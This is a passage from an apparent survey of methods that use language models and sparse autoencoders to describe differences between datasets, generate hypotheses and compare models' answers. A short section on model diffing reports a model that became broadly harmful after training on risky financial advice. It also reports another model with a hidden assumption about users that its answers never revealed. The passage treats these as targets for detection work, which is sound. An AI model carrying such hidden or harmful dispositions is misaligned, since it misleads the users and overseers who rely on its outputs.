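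Five random texts may not show the difference. To find typical texts, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two collections apart. They drew some samples from the 5% of texts that it classified most confidently, some from the top 20% and some from the whole collection. The explainer wrote two candidate descriptions for each of ten sets of samples at each level, for a total of 60. The verifier, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, then scored each candidate on 400 random pairs, and the system returned the best five.

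Zhong and colleagues made training data for both the explainer and the verifier, since neither model had been built for this work. They collected 302 properties, such as "loves school", had GPT-3 write texts with each property, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that lacked it. The explainer learned to name the property from five texts that had it and five that did not, and the verifier learned to pick the text that had a given property.

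For the main test, the researchers took 54 classification datasets that came with human descriptions of what the positive class had in common. They rated the system's five descriptions against the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had written them. The table shows how often at least one of the five had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human description.

| Explainer model | Trained for the task | Verifier reranks | Close to the human description |
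|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | No | No | 7% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | No | Yes | 31% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | 61% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | 76% |

Reranking alone more than quadrupled the untrained explainer's success rate. The best system's top-ranked description succeeded on 59% of the datasets. A version that could only repeat descriptions from the training data reached 19%, so the trained model did more than recall them.

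### Mistakes in the datasets

The human descriptions were not always right. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues checked the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its creators had taken the "objective" sentences from plot summaries and the "subjective" ones from film reviews. A model could therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising reviews, without detecting subjectivity. Both descriptions had received the benchmark's lowest rating because they did not match the human ones, and they account for two of the best system's six complete misses.

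The system also found shortcuts, accidental patterns that let a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from or contradicts the first. The system reported that the contradicting sentences more often contain a negative statement. Other researchers had established this in 2018, and some models had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a word such as "not" appeared.

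The system described spam in a collection of text messages as having "a higher number of hyperlinks". To test whether a filter trained on these messages relied on links, the researchers gave one with 99% accuracy ten of their own work messages that contained links. It classified all ten as spam, and all ten as ordinary once the links were removed. The sample is tiny, but the test changed only the links, so it supports a claim about the filter as well as the data.

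The verifier was the weaker part of the system. It could not reliably tell whether a message contained a hyperlink, which a few lines of ordinary code can do. Even with the correct human description, it made many errors in separating the two classes. In one comparison, human judges replaced the verifier and scored descriptions of ten clusters of encyclopedia text. The system's descriptions scored 0.80, and an expert's scored 0.77. But the expert read only 20 texts per cluster and also picked the best of the system's five descriptions for each cluster, so the 0.80 reflects some human help.

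### True descriptions that nobody needs

A description can correctly distinguish two collections of text without being useful. If a teacher wants to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" separates the two groups perfectly but doesn't help the teacher. This example comes from *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023). They gave the explainer the user's goal along with the sample texts, then evaluated the descriptions on two separate criteria.

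Validity measures whether the difference exists:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_B}[T(h,x)]$$

Here $T(h,x)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how certain human raters are that the description $h$ is true of the text $x$. The prize example would have a validity of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Relevance is a rating of 2, 1 or 0 for how directly the description bears on the goal. For the essays, "write in first person" would get 2, "use the word 'I'" would get 1 and "argue for abortion" would get 0.

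The researchers built 300 artificial problems, each with two differences, to test whether the explainer used the goal. In a typical problem, one collection is mostly about sports and the other mostly about art, but the first is also entirely in English and the second entirely in French. If the user asks about topic, "is in English" is the wrong answer, even though it has the highest possible validity. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the system gave the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% with the goal but no verifier.

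Zhong and colleagues gathered 675 real problems from business, social science, the humanities, health and machine learning, with about 17,000 texts in each collection. Three of the researchers rated 400 candidate descriptions for 100 of these problems, without knowing which ones the explainer had written after seeing the problem's goal. Descriptions written with the goal got the top relevance rating 79% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

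The full system produced 3,296 descriptions. Checking them with human raters was expensive, so the researchers hand-picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to hold up, and tested them on held-out data. Thirteen passed a statistical test that allows for about one false discovery in ten. Because these 21 were hand-picked, their pass rate is not an estimate for the other descriptions. One of the thirteen was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the parent airline do.

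The verifier gave this difference a validity of 0.38, while the human raters gave it 0.16. In all five cases that the study describes in detail, the verifier's figure was higher, at about 1.4 to 3 times the human figure. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, since the system chose its descriptions using the same texts that it used to compute the verifier's figure. The verifier still ranked the differences by size fairly well, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human scores.

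A valid and relevant description can also lead readers to a wrong conclusion about causes. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Zhong and colleagues point out that this might be because women mention people of all kinds more often, not because family matters more to them. Comparing two collections cannot show which explanation is correct.

### From texts to images

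The same division of labour works for images. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, in which one model captions 20 images from each set and GPT-4 proposes differences between the two groups of captions. CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, then measures how well every image in both sets matches each proposed phrase. VisDiff ranks the phrases by AUROC, the probability that a random image from one set matches the phrase better than a random image from the other. AUROC plays the same role here as classification accuracy, but it uses graded match scores instead of yes-or-no judgments.

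VisDiff's top answer scored 61% on the hardest 50 of 187 test pairs, and the best of its top five answers scored 80%, with half credit for partial matches. One of these hard pairs was people practising yoga on a mountain and people meditating on one. Dunlap and colleagues also compared ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it. ImageNetV2's pictures of dining tables had more people posing for the camera. *ImageSet2Text*, a 2025 system that describes a whole set of images at once, provided better input than single captions in five of six cases.

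In most real collections, the interesting difference affects only a few items. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, studied this problem with pictures of cars, pedestrians and road signs. One driving dataset they used contains 784,444 labelled vehicles, of which 42 are ambulances. They added similar images that lacked the property being sought to both sets being compared. Accuracy held up until about half the images were filler, then dropped rapidly, and no method was reliable when the difference was very rare.

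Current models can read many images at once, so Truetsch and colleagues also gave one model 100 images from each set and asked it to find and rank the differences in a single step. On images found by web search, its top answer scored 64%, compared with 73% for the version with a separate ranking step. On diluted sets, the single-step version fell behind much faster, because it never saw most of the images.

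The model also failed a control in which the researchers shuffled the two sets together completely, so that no real difference remained. It still named the original difference in 35% of cases. Each shuffled set contained two visible clusters, such as pedestrians with and without hats, and the model apparently reported the contrast between the clusters as a contrast between the sets. A ranking step that averages over each whole set does not reward this mistake, because the two averages are the same.

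With the ranking step, the system compared pedestrians in Singapore with those in Boston. Truetsch and colleagues confirmed all of its top eight descriptions using the dataset's labels or public statistics. Five of the eight were about construction workers and building sites, so the list contained fewer than eight separate findings.

### Counting latents instead of asking for differences

An explainer model that reads samples can only propose what the samples happen to show. The SAE method of Jiang and colleagues checks every text for tens of thousands of properties before any language model proposes a difference. It works in five steps:

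1. The reader model processes all the texts in both collections, and the SAE records which latents are active in each.
2. For each latent, the method computes the percentage of texts in which it is active on at least one token, and subtracts one collection's percentage from the other's.
3. It keeps up to 200 latents with the largest differences, and a language model writes new labels for them.
4. A language model merges the labels into at most ten descriptions.
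5. A judge model reads every text and decides whether each description applies.

Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE method with two methods that use only language models. Both have a model list the differences between each pair of answers to the same prompt. One then summarises the lists, and the other groups similar items. These methods processed roughly 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE method to produce the descriptions. The difference was largest when contrasting one model with nine others (3.5 million tokens against 25 million or more), because the SAE processes each answer once and the result can be reused in every comparison.

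On simple problems with known answers, a language model did just as well as the SAE method. The researchers compared films of one genre with other films, and chatbot answers with the same answers rewritten in a new tone. For genre, the SAE method scored 0.75 out of 1 and a plain request to GPT-5 scored 0.90. For tone, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78. GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own.

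The SAE's advantage was clearer in a search for rare patterns within a single collection. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. In one version, the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis. The method looks for two latents that occur together unusually often although their labels have little to do with each other, and measures this by normalised pointwise mutual information:

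$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Ten artificial texts in a thousand are enough to produce a high score. If a "Croatian" latent and an "emoji" latent are both active in those ten texts and nowhere else, each latent has probability 0.01 of being active, as do both together, and the score is log 100 / log 100 = 1, the maximum. If the emoji latent is also active in 40 other texts, the score is about 0.65.

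The SAE method recovered the planted patterns. When the researchers gave a language model the same texts in ten shuffled orders and asked for surprising correlations, it found the patterns in some orders and missed them in others, even with random sampling turned off. In a larger test, they gave it ten batches of 1,000 texts, with planted texts making up 1% of the total. It detected baseball talk written in slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

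The SAE returns many pairs of latents, which a person has to look through. In this test, the researchers could pick out the relevant pairs with keywords because they knew which patterns they had planted. The SAE can also find only patterns it has latents for. A smaller SAE with about 16,000 latents recovered none of the patterns, probably because it often lacked the latents it needed, such as one for Croatian.

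In 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an openly documented chatbot, the same search found that mathematical prompts went together with the word "hope" in the answers. This was because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct", a sentence that came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written them.

Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers one by one. Tulu-3 produced the sentence when a problem had several parts and featured a character, sometimes even for programming questions. A comparable Llama model never produced it. As with the links in spam, a description of the training data led to a prediction about the model, and new inputs confirmed it.

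### Comparing models by their answers

Comparing two models' answers has become a major use of these methods. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes the differences as "vibes", scales such as formal to friendly on which two answers can differ. GPT-4o reads a few pairs of answers and proposes scales. Two judge models then score each pair −1, 0 or 1, in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges barely agree or if the average score is close to zero. It then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers the remaining scales fail to tell apart.

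The researchers applied this to Llama 3 70B, which users liked about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus even though it did worse on standard tests. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. A simple classifier using such scales identified Llama's answer 80% of the time and the user's preferred answer 61% of the time. With a fixed list of ten scales that GPT-4o had written without seeing any answers, the figures were 72% and 61%. Reading the answers therefore helped to identify the model but did little to explain what users liked. A link between tone and preference also doesn't show that users chose an answer for its tone, since a friendly answer may also be more accurate.

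In an earlier project, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and noted ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but it missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it answers the literal question where people pick up hidden meaning. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o fails to detect these weaknesses because it has them too.

Jiang and colleagues used their SAE method to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than the next model and invited further interaction 46 points more often. In one example, a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with a question about a basket, and Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before. The language-model method that groups similar differences also found the 46-point gap in invitations, along with an 18-point gap in acknowledging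 ambiguity.

In these comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the latents, turned the labels into descriptions and then judged which answers the descriptions fitted. It judged one answer at a time without seeing the name of the model that wrote it, so it could not simply favour the expected result. But if Gemini interprets a vague phrase such as "clarifies ambiguities" too broadly when writing a description, it will probably do the same when judging, and the error will not show in the percentages.

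The percentages also combine two different things. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, separate how often a described behaviour appears in either answer (frequency, $f$) from how often the description then points to the right model (accuracy, $a$). The difference between the two models' percentages is roughly

$$f a - f(1-a) = f\,(2a - 1)$$

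A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases, always in the same model, gives a difference of 0.10. A behaviour that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time gives the same difference. The rare behaviour may be a real quirk, while the common one barely helps to tell the models apart.

Kempf and colleagues used these measures to compare the SAE method with an improved method that relies on language models alone. Both methods derived descriptions from answers to 1,000 real user prompts and were tested on 500 others. They scored similarly on frequency and accuracy and differed mainly in the kind of description they produced. One comparison was between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to the language-model method, the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while according to the SAE method, it uses more pipe and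 hyphen characters, the symbols used to draw such tables.

The researchers checked this finding by counting tables with a text-matching rule, which found them in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. When a description is concrete enough for ordinary code to check, a count like this avoids having one language model grade another's work.

The researchers also tested both methods on a small model known to have become more generally harmful after training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language-model method's description of it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only that method detected that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

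A second model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method detected this, though they did detect that the model's answers were shorter and poorer, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in the answers they collected, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it.

Comparing probabilities instead of finished answers can show more. *BehaviorBox*, a 2025 method, groups and labels the contexts where one model gives the words of a text a higher probability than another does. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the hidden assumption.

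## Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

A data-driven hypothesis is a claim that texts with a certain property tend to have a certain outcome, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". Describing how spam differs from ordinary mail is the simplest case, because the outcome has only two values. Social scientists also study outcomes such as star ratings, and they usually want a list of distinct hypotheses instead of one best description.

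"Many of these headlines are about politics" is a summary, since it leaves out the outcome, clicks. "Headlines about politics get fewer clicks" is a hypothesis. "Removing the politics from a headline will bring it more clicks" is a causal claim, and it may be false even if the hypothesis is true, for instance if the political stories got fewer clicks because they were dull.

Data from the news site Upworthy come unusually close to showing what causes people to click on a headline. The site randomly showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same article, so differences between articles cannot explain why one headline got more clicks than another. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered. Slides from a 2026 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) accordingly treat hypothesis generation as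 a first step, in which AI finds what to measure in the texts and how it relates to an outcome. Economists then analyse the findings with their conventional methods.

### Learning from failed predictions

The obvious approach is to show a language model some labelled examples and ask what distinguishes them. But a prompt has room for only part of a large dataset, and models may not make good use of every example in a long one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, therefore designed HypoGeniC to work through the data one example at a time:

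1. The explainer model reads a few labelled examples and writes a first set of hypotheses.
2. For each further example, the algorithm takes the hypotheses with the highest rewards. A language model predicts the label with each of them in turn, and the algorithm updates their rewards.
3. If enough of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool of failures.
4. Once the pool contains ten examples, the explainer model reads them and writes new hypotheses. The algorithm keeps whichever old and new hypotheses have the highest rewards.

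The reward of hypothesis $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{|S_i|} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{|S_i|}}$$

where $S_i$ is the set of examples on which the algorithm has tried the hypothesis, $t$ is the number of examples so far and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term is the accuracy, and the second is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 100. A hypothesis with 60 correct predictions out of 80 has a reward of 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.87, and one with 7 out of 10 has 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04. The algorithm prefers the second, because ten trials are too few to dismiss it.

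Zhou and colleagues ran HypoGeniC with GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral, using 200 training and 300 test examples for each task. In one artificial task, customers always bought shoes in the colour of their shirt. The data also included their age, height, hat and bag, but all three models found the rule.

The real tasks were to tell genuine hotel reviews from fictitious ones and to pick the more popular of two headlines or two tweets. On the reviews, Claude 2.1 reached 75% accuracy using its hypotheses, compared with 51% using three labelled examples instead. Accuracy on headlines improved much less, from 55–60% to 60–64%, depending on the model. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best result across many settings.

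Accuracy also depends on which model applies the hypotheses. Hypotheses that GPT-3.5 wrote about hotel reviews gave 57% accuracy when GPT-3.5 applied them and 75% when Claude 2.1 did. A true hypothesis may therefore score low because the model applying it is weak.

One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, that mentions of future travel plans suggest a genuine review, contradicted a 2011 study that had linked the word "future" to fake reviews. Zhou and colleagues point out that the word alone is ambiguous, since a reviewer may also use it to vow never to stay at the hotel again.

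### Selecting latents that predict the outcome

HypoGeniC calls a language model for every hypothesis it tries on every example, so a large dataset makes it slow and expensive. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, do most of the search with ordinary statistics. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train an SAE on these vectors. Jiang and colleagues compare datasets with a large general-purpose SAE, but this one learns from the dataset under study and is much smaller, with at most 4,096 latents.
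2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents and discards nearly all of them.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that strongly activate a remaining latent and ten that weakly activate it, and names a property that distinguishes the first ten. It does this three times. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, checks 200 texts for each proposed property, and the method keeps the property that best matches the latent.

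For a numerical outcome, the regression in the second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $y$ contains their outcomes, $Z$ contains the values of the latents in each text, and $\beta$ has one coefficient per latent. The penalty $\lambda$ makes most coefficients exactly zero. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ until the number of latents with nonzero coefficients equals the number of hypotheses the researcher wants, which is 20 in the main experiments.

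The regression selects latents, but the researcher gets sentences, and a sentence may describe its latent badly. Movva and colleagues measure how well a property predicts an outcome by its separation, the difference between the average outcome with the property and without it. Speeches in the US Congress that criticised the administration's handling of the Iraq war, for example, were 45 percentage points less likely than others to come from a Republican. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the researchers proved that the separation of the description differs from that of the latent by at most

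$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\text{property absent}),\ P(\text{latent inactive})\big)}$$

Precision is how often the latent is active when the property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the latent is active. For example, a latent might have a separation of 0.30 and a description with precision 0.90 and recall 0.85. If the property and the latent are each absent from 95% of texts, δ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the description must have a separation of at least 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. This guarantee is of little use for headlines, where most of the significant hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, so their support comes from the test on held-out data.

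In that test, the verifier checks each held-out text for all 20 properties, and a second regression estimates the link between each property and the outcome while holding the other 19 constant. A hypothesis that repeats another is unlikely to pass. The table shows how many hypotheses out of 20 were significant on each of three datasets: pairs of Upworthy headlines, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and congressional speeches with the speaker's party.

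| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost and time for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02, 10 hours |

NLParam describes the neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome, and BERTopic is a topic model whose labels come from a language model. Because NLParam and HypoGeniC are so expensive, Movva and colleagues ran them on only 20,000 of the 114,000 training excerpts from speeches.

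HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted the star ratings slightly better than those of HypotheSAEs, explaining 78% of the variance compared with 76%. But one of HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific hypotheses, for instance about food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

For the conference version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, three researchers in computational science rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they found 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. BERTopic, the next best method, produced seven that were both.

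Movva and colleagues also checked whether the method adds anything to older research on the same speeches. Economists had published a list of 300 short phrases that mark a speaker's party. A regression on these phrases predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run raised this to 0.74. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret than the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" pointed to Democrats because, according to the corresponding hypothesis, their speeches criticise oil companies.

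### Recovering planted hypotheses

Nobody knows the full list of true hypotheses for real headlines or speeches, so researchers also build datasets with known answers. Movva and colleagues took Wikipedia articles and assigned an outcome of 1 to those in any of the five most common topics, so a perfect method would return those five topics.

HypotheSAEs found two of them exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. The other three answers were too narrow or too broad, such as "is about a New York State Route" for roads in the northeastern United States. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, measured how well each answer matched its topic. HypotheSAEs averaged 0.58 with five planted topics and 0.47 with 15. HypoGeniC averaged 0.15 and 0.12, although it had recovered the rule about shoes perfectly.

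The shoe rule accounts for every example, whereas each Wikipedia topic accounts for only a few. HypoGeniC scores a hypothesis by its accuracy on all the examples it is tested on, so a correct hypothesis about one of the five topics scores low. The regression in HypotheSAEs combines latents and can keep one that explains only part of the outcome.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

A hypothesis is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed at most 5% of the time. Suppose a researcher tests 200 hypotheses and every one is false. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 200 × 0.05 = 10 will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that none pass is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. A language model can write 200 hypotheses in minutes, and because it makes all of them sound sensible, those that pass by luck will not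 stand out.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each hypothesis has to pass at 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the expected number of false positives falls from 10 to 0.05. However, real but weak links often fail such a strict test.

Movva and colleagues corrected for 20 tests, with a threshold of 0.0025, even though their regression had searched through as many as 4,096 latents. This is legitimate because the search used the training data and the tests used held-out data, where a latent that looked predictive by chance during training has no advantage.

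Splitting the data this way leaves little data in each part if a survey has only a few hundred answers. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead tests every latent of a ready-made SAE, about 10,000 of them, on the same texts. Uncorrected tests at the 5% level could produce 500 false finds. Carlson's procedure allows a few errors in exchange for finding more real differences. The researcher chooses a number $k$, and the procedure limits the probability of $k$ or more false finds. A variant limits the probability that false finds exceed a chosen share of all finds.

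A language model describes the latents only after the tests, so nobody can look at the data and then choose hypotheses that are likely to pass. The guarantee covers the latents but not their descriptions, so if the language model misdescribes a latent that does differ between two groups, the hypothesis is still false. Carlson therefore scores each description separately on held-out texts. The method was applied to data from three published economic studies, where it reproduced some of their findings, refined others and produced new ones.

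### Confounding

Corrections for multiple testing guard against chance findings, but a real correlation can still mislead. In HypotheSAEs' list of hypotheses, the strongest predictor of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which easily passed the corrected test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) found that members of the majority party say this phrase most, whichever party that is. Republicans had the majority in the sessions that supplied 95% of the speeches.

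Holding the majority is a confounder here, a third factor that is correlated with both the property and the outcome. Testing on the held-out speeches could not reveal it because they came from the same sessions, just as testing on the held-out newsgroup posts could not reveal that the classifier relied on "Posting".

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, let the researcher name possible confounders in advance. A covariate is a known attribute of each text, such as its date or topic. They cite earlier research in which talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party, simply because some states have much more public land than others. Here is how that can happen, with invented figures:

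| Speeches | Number that mention parks | Republican share of those | Republican share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from western states | 400 | 70% | 70% |
| 1,000 from other states | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| All 2,000 | 450 | 67% | 52% |

Within each region, mentioning parks doesn't help predict party. Across all the speeches, however, the Republican share is 15 percentage points higher among those that mention parks, because they mostly come from the more Republican region.

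Xu and colleagues keep the first and last steps of HypotheSAEs and change the regression. One version subtracts each group's average from both the latents and the outcome:

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}$$

Here $z_{i,m}$ is the value of latent $m$ in text $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome and $g_i$ is the group the text belongs to. The regression then uses only differences within groups, so the link between parks and party disappears. This version also gives more weight to texts from small groups, so that a large group does not dominate the fit.

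Subtracting averages does not help if a difference changes direction, for instance if one party talks more about a topic before 2011 and less afterwards. The second version handles this by adding a column for the product of each latent and each covariate. A latent whose effects in the two periods cancel out can then still get a large coefficient in one of these columns.

The researchers tested both versions by planting differences in summaries of congressional bills. GPT-4.1 rated how closely the resulting hypotheses matched the planted ones, from 0 to 1:

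| Method | Planted differences as common as others | Planted differences rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HypotheSAEs regression | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Group averages subtracted, small groups weighted up | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Latents multiplied by covariates | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Language model reads texts with their covariates | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Control: language model contrasts two random groups | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

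The control shows how much a method can score just by naming topics common in the bills. When the planted differences were rare, the standard regression scored hardly any better than the control. Each new version succeeded only at the problem it was built for, so a researcher has to judge beforehand whether a reversal is likely. Simply giving a language model the covariates did not work, and they did not consistently help a stronger model, GPT-5.4, either.

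On real data, experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses that only one of the two methods had found. Those from the version with subtracted averages scored 3.1 out of 5, and those from the standard regression scored 2.5. This is weak evidence because there were only ten such hypotheses and two raters per dataset.

The method corrects only for factors the researcher thinks to include. For the congressional speeches, Xu and colleagues chose a covariate that separates policy discussion from procedural talk. Procedural talk remained prominent in the results of both methods, and the covariate does not record which party had the majority. Xu and colleagues also warn that an adjusted hypothesis is not a causal claim.

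### Agents that run their own tests

Sengupta and colleagues object that earlier methods judge hypotheses by prediction alone, whereas a scientist who finds a link looks for other explanations and tests those too. Their system, ExperiGen, automates this with two agents based on language models:

1. The Generator reads a summary of the data and the hypotheses accepted so far, and proposes a new one that is plausible and different.
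2. The Experimenter decides what to measure and what to control for. It writes and runs code for the statistical test, and a language model labels properties that code cannot detect.
3. The Generator reads the results and revises the hypothesis, for example by asking for another control. The two agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system accepts the hypothesis if it passes a corrected test.

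ExperiGen at first found the same link between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republicans. The Generator then proposed the session as a possible confounder. When the Experimenter controlled for the session, the link vanished, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. No researcher had to name this confounder in advance, but the dataset had to record the session.

ExperiGen can also test hypotheses that compare texts with one another. In a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, it found that the first people to respond succeeded in doing so 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for others. HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs cannot test such hypotheses because they label each text separately. ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as the earlier methods. When data scientists reviewed the accepted hypotheses, they rejected fewer than 5% of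 ExperiGen's and 20% to 25% of the earlier methods'.

The correction in the fourth step covers the rounds spent on one hypothesis but not the number of hypotheses the Generator proposes. If the Generator proposed 200 false hypotheses and each had a 5% chance of passing, ten would pass on average. Sengupta and colleagues therefore also count how many hypotheses remain significant on held-out data, with a further correction.

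They compared the methods on HypoBench, a benchmark for hypothesis generation, using five of its real tasks: detecting deception, AI-generated text and mental stress, and predicting which arguments persuade and which headlines get clicks. Each task has one test set like the training data and one from a different source. GPT-4o made the predictions. Averaged over the ten test sets, its accuracy was as follows:

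| What GPT-4o received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ExperiGen's hypotheses | 81% |
| HypoGeniC's hypotheses | 76% |
| Three labelled examples | 74% |
| Only the task | 72% |
| HypotheSAEs' hypotheses | 70% |

GPT-4o did slightly better with no hypotheses than with those from HypotheSAEs. The HypoBench tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples each, which is probably too few to train a good SAE. The result also shows that much of the accuracy on such benchmarks comes from what the predicting model already knows. A set of hypotheses that reaches 76% accuracy on these tasks does only four points better than no hypotheses.

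Five professors reviewed 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion, together with the tests behind them. They considered 22 novel and 19 worth pursuing as research. They did not rate hypotheses from other methods or from people, so these figures have no baseline.

Sengupta and colleagues also tested one hypothesis in an experiment with a large consumer brand. The hypothesis was that sign-up forms get 3.8 times as many conversions if they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. The company randomly assigned half of its visitors to the existing page and half to a page with the new design. The new page produced about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344%. Because assignment was random, the increase can be attributed to the design as a whole, but not to the centring or the shadow separately. A single success also does not show how often such hypotheses would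 hold up in experiments.

### What predicts a label and what a classifier uses

A classifier trained on the same labels may not use the properties that these hypotheses name, just as the toy spam filter ignored capitals. In the experiments on hotel reviews, a fine-tuned RoBERTa was 84% accurate on reviews like those it was trained on, but 73% accurate on reviews of hotels in other cities, taken from other websites. Claude 2.1, using HypoGeniC's hypotheses, was 70% accurate on the first kind of review and 75% accurate on the second. RoBERTa had evidently learned patterns specific to the original reviews, so the hypotheses do not explain its decisions.

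A researcher can study the classifier itself by replacing the true labels with the classifier's predictions and running HypotheSAEs again. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs similarly to find spurious correlations in existing predictive models. The latents that HypotheSAEs selects would predict the classifier's output, but they come from a separate embedding model, and the classifier might respond to something merely correlated with them.

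Describing the classifier's own neurons is more direct but seems harder. In one experiment, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* replaced the SAE with a small network that learned to predict the outcome through 20 neurons. GPT-4o's descriptions fitted these neurons less well than the SAE's latents, with an average F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.84. Of the 60 resulting hypotheses, 30 were significant, compared with 45 for the SAE.

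A classifier trained on the congressional speeches would probably learn to associate "I ask unanimous consent" with Republicans, because the phrase predicts the labels in both the training and the held-out data. The hypothesis that the phrase indicates a Republican speaker would then describe the classifier correctly, even though it is wrong about politicians. Controlling for the session would remove it from a list of hypotheses about politics. Testing it as an explanation of the classifier means adding the phrase to speeches by Democrats and seeing whether the predictions change.

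## Describing what a unit inside a model responds to

A classifier computes many numbers before its prediction, and a language model can try to describe what those numbers depend on. A unit description is a short account of which inputs make a unit respond strongly, such as "mentions of prizes". HypotheSAEs writes such descriptions of latents to learn about texts. Other researchers write them to find out how a network works, and some hope to detect behaviour, such as deception, that may not be obvious from a model's answers.

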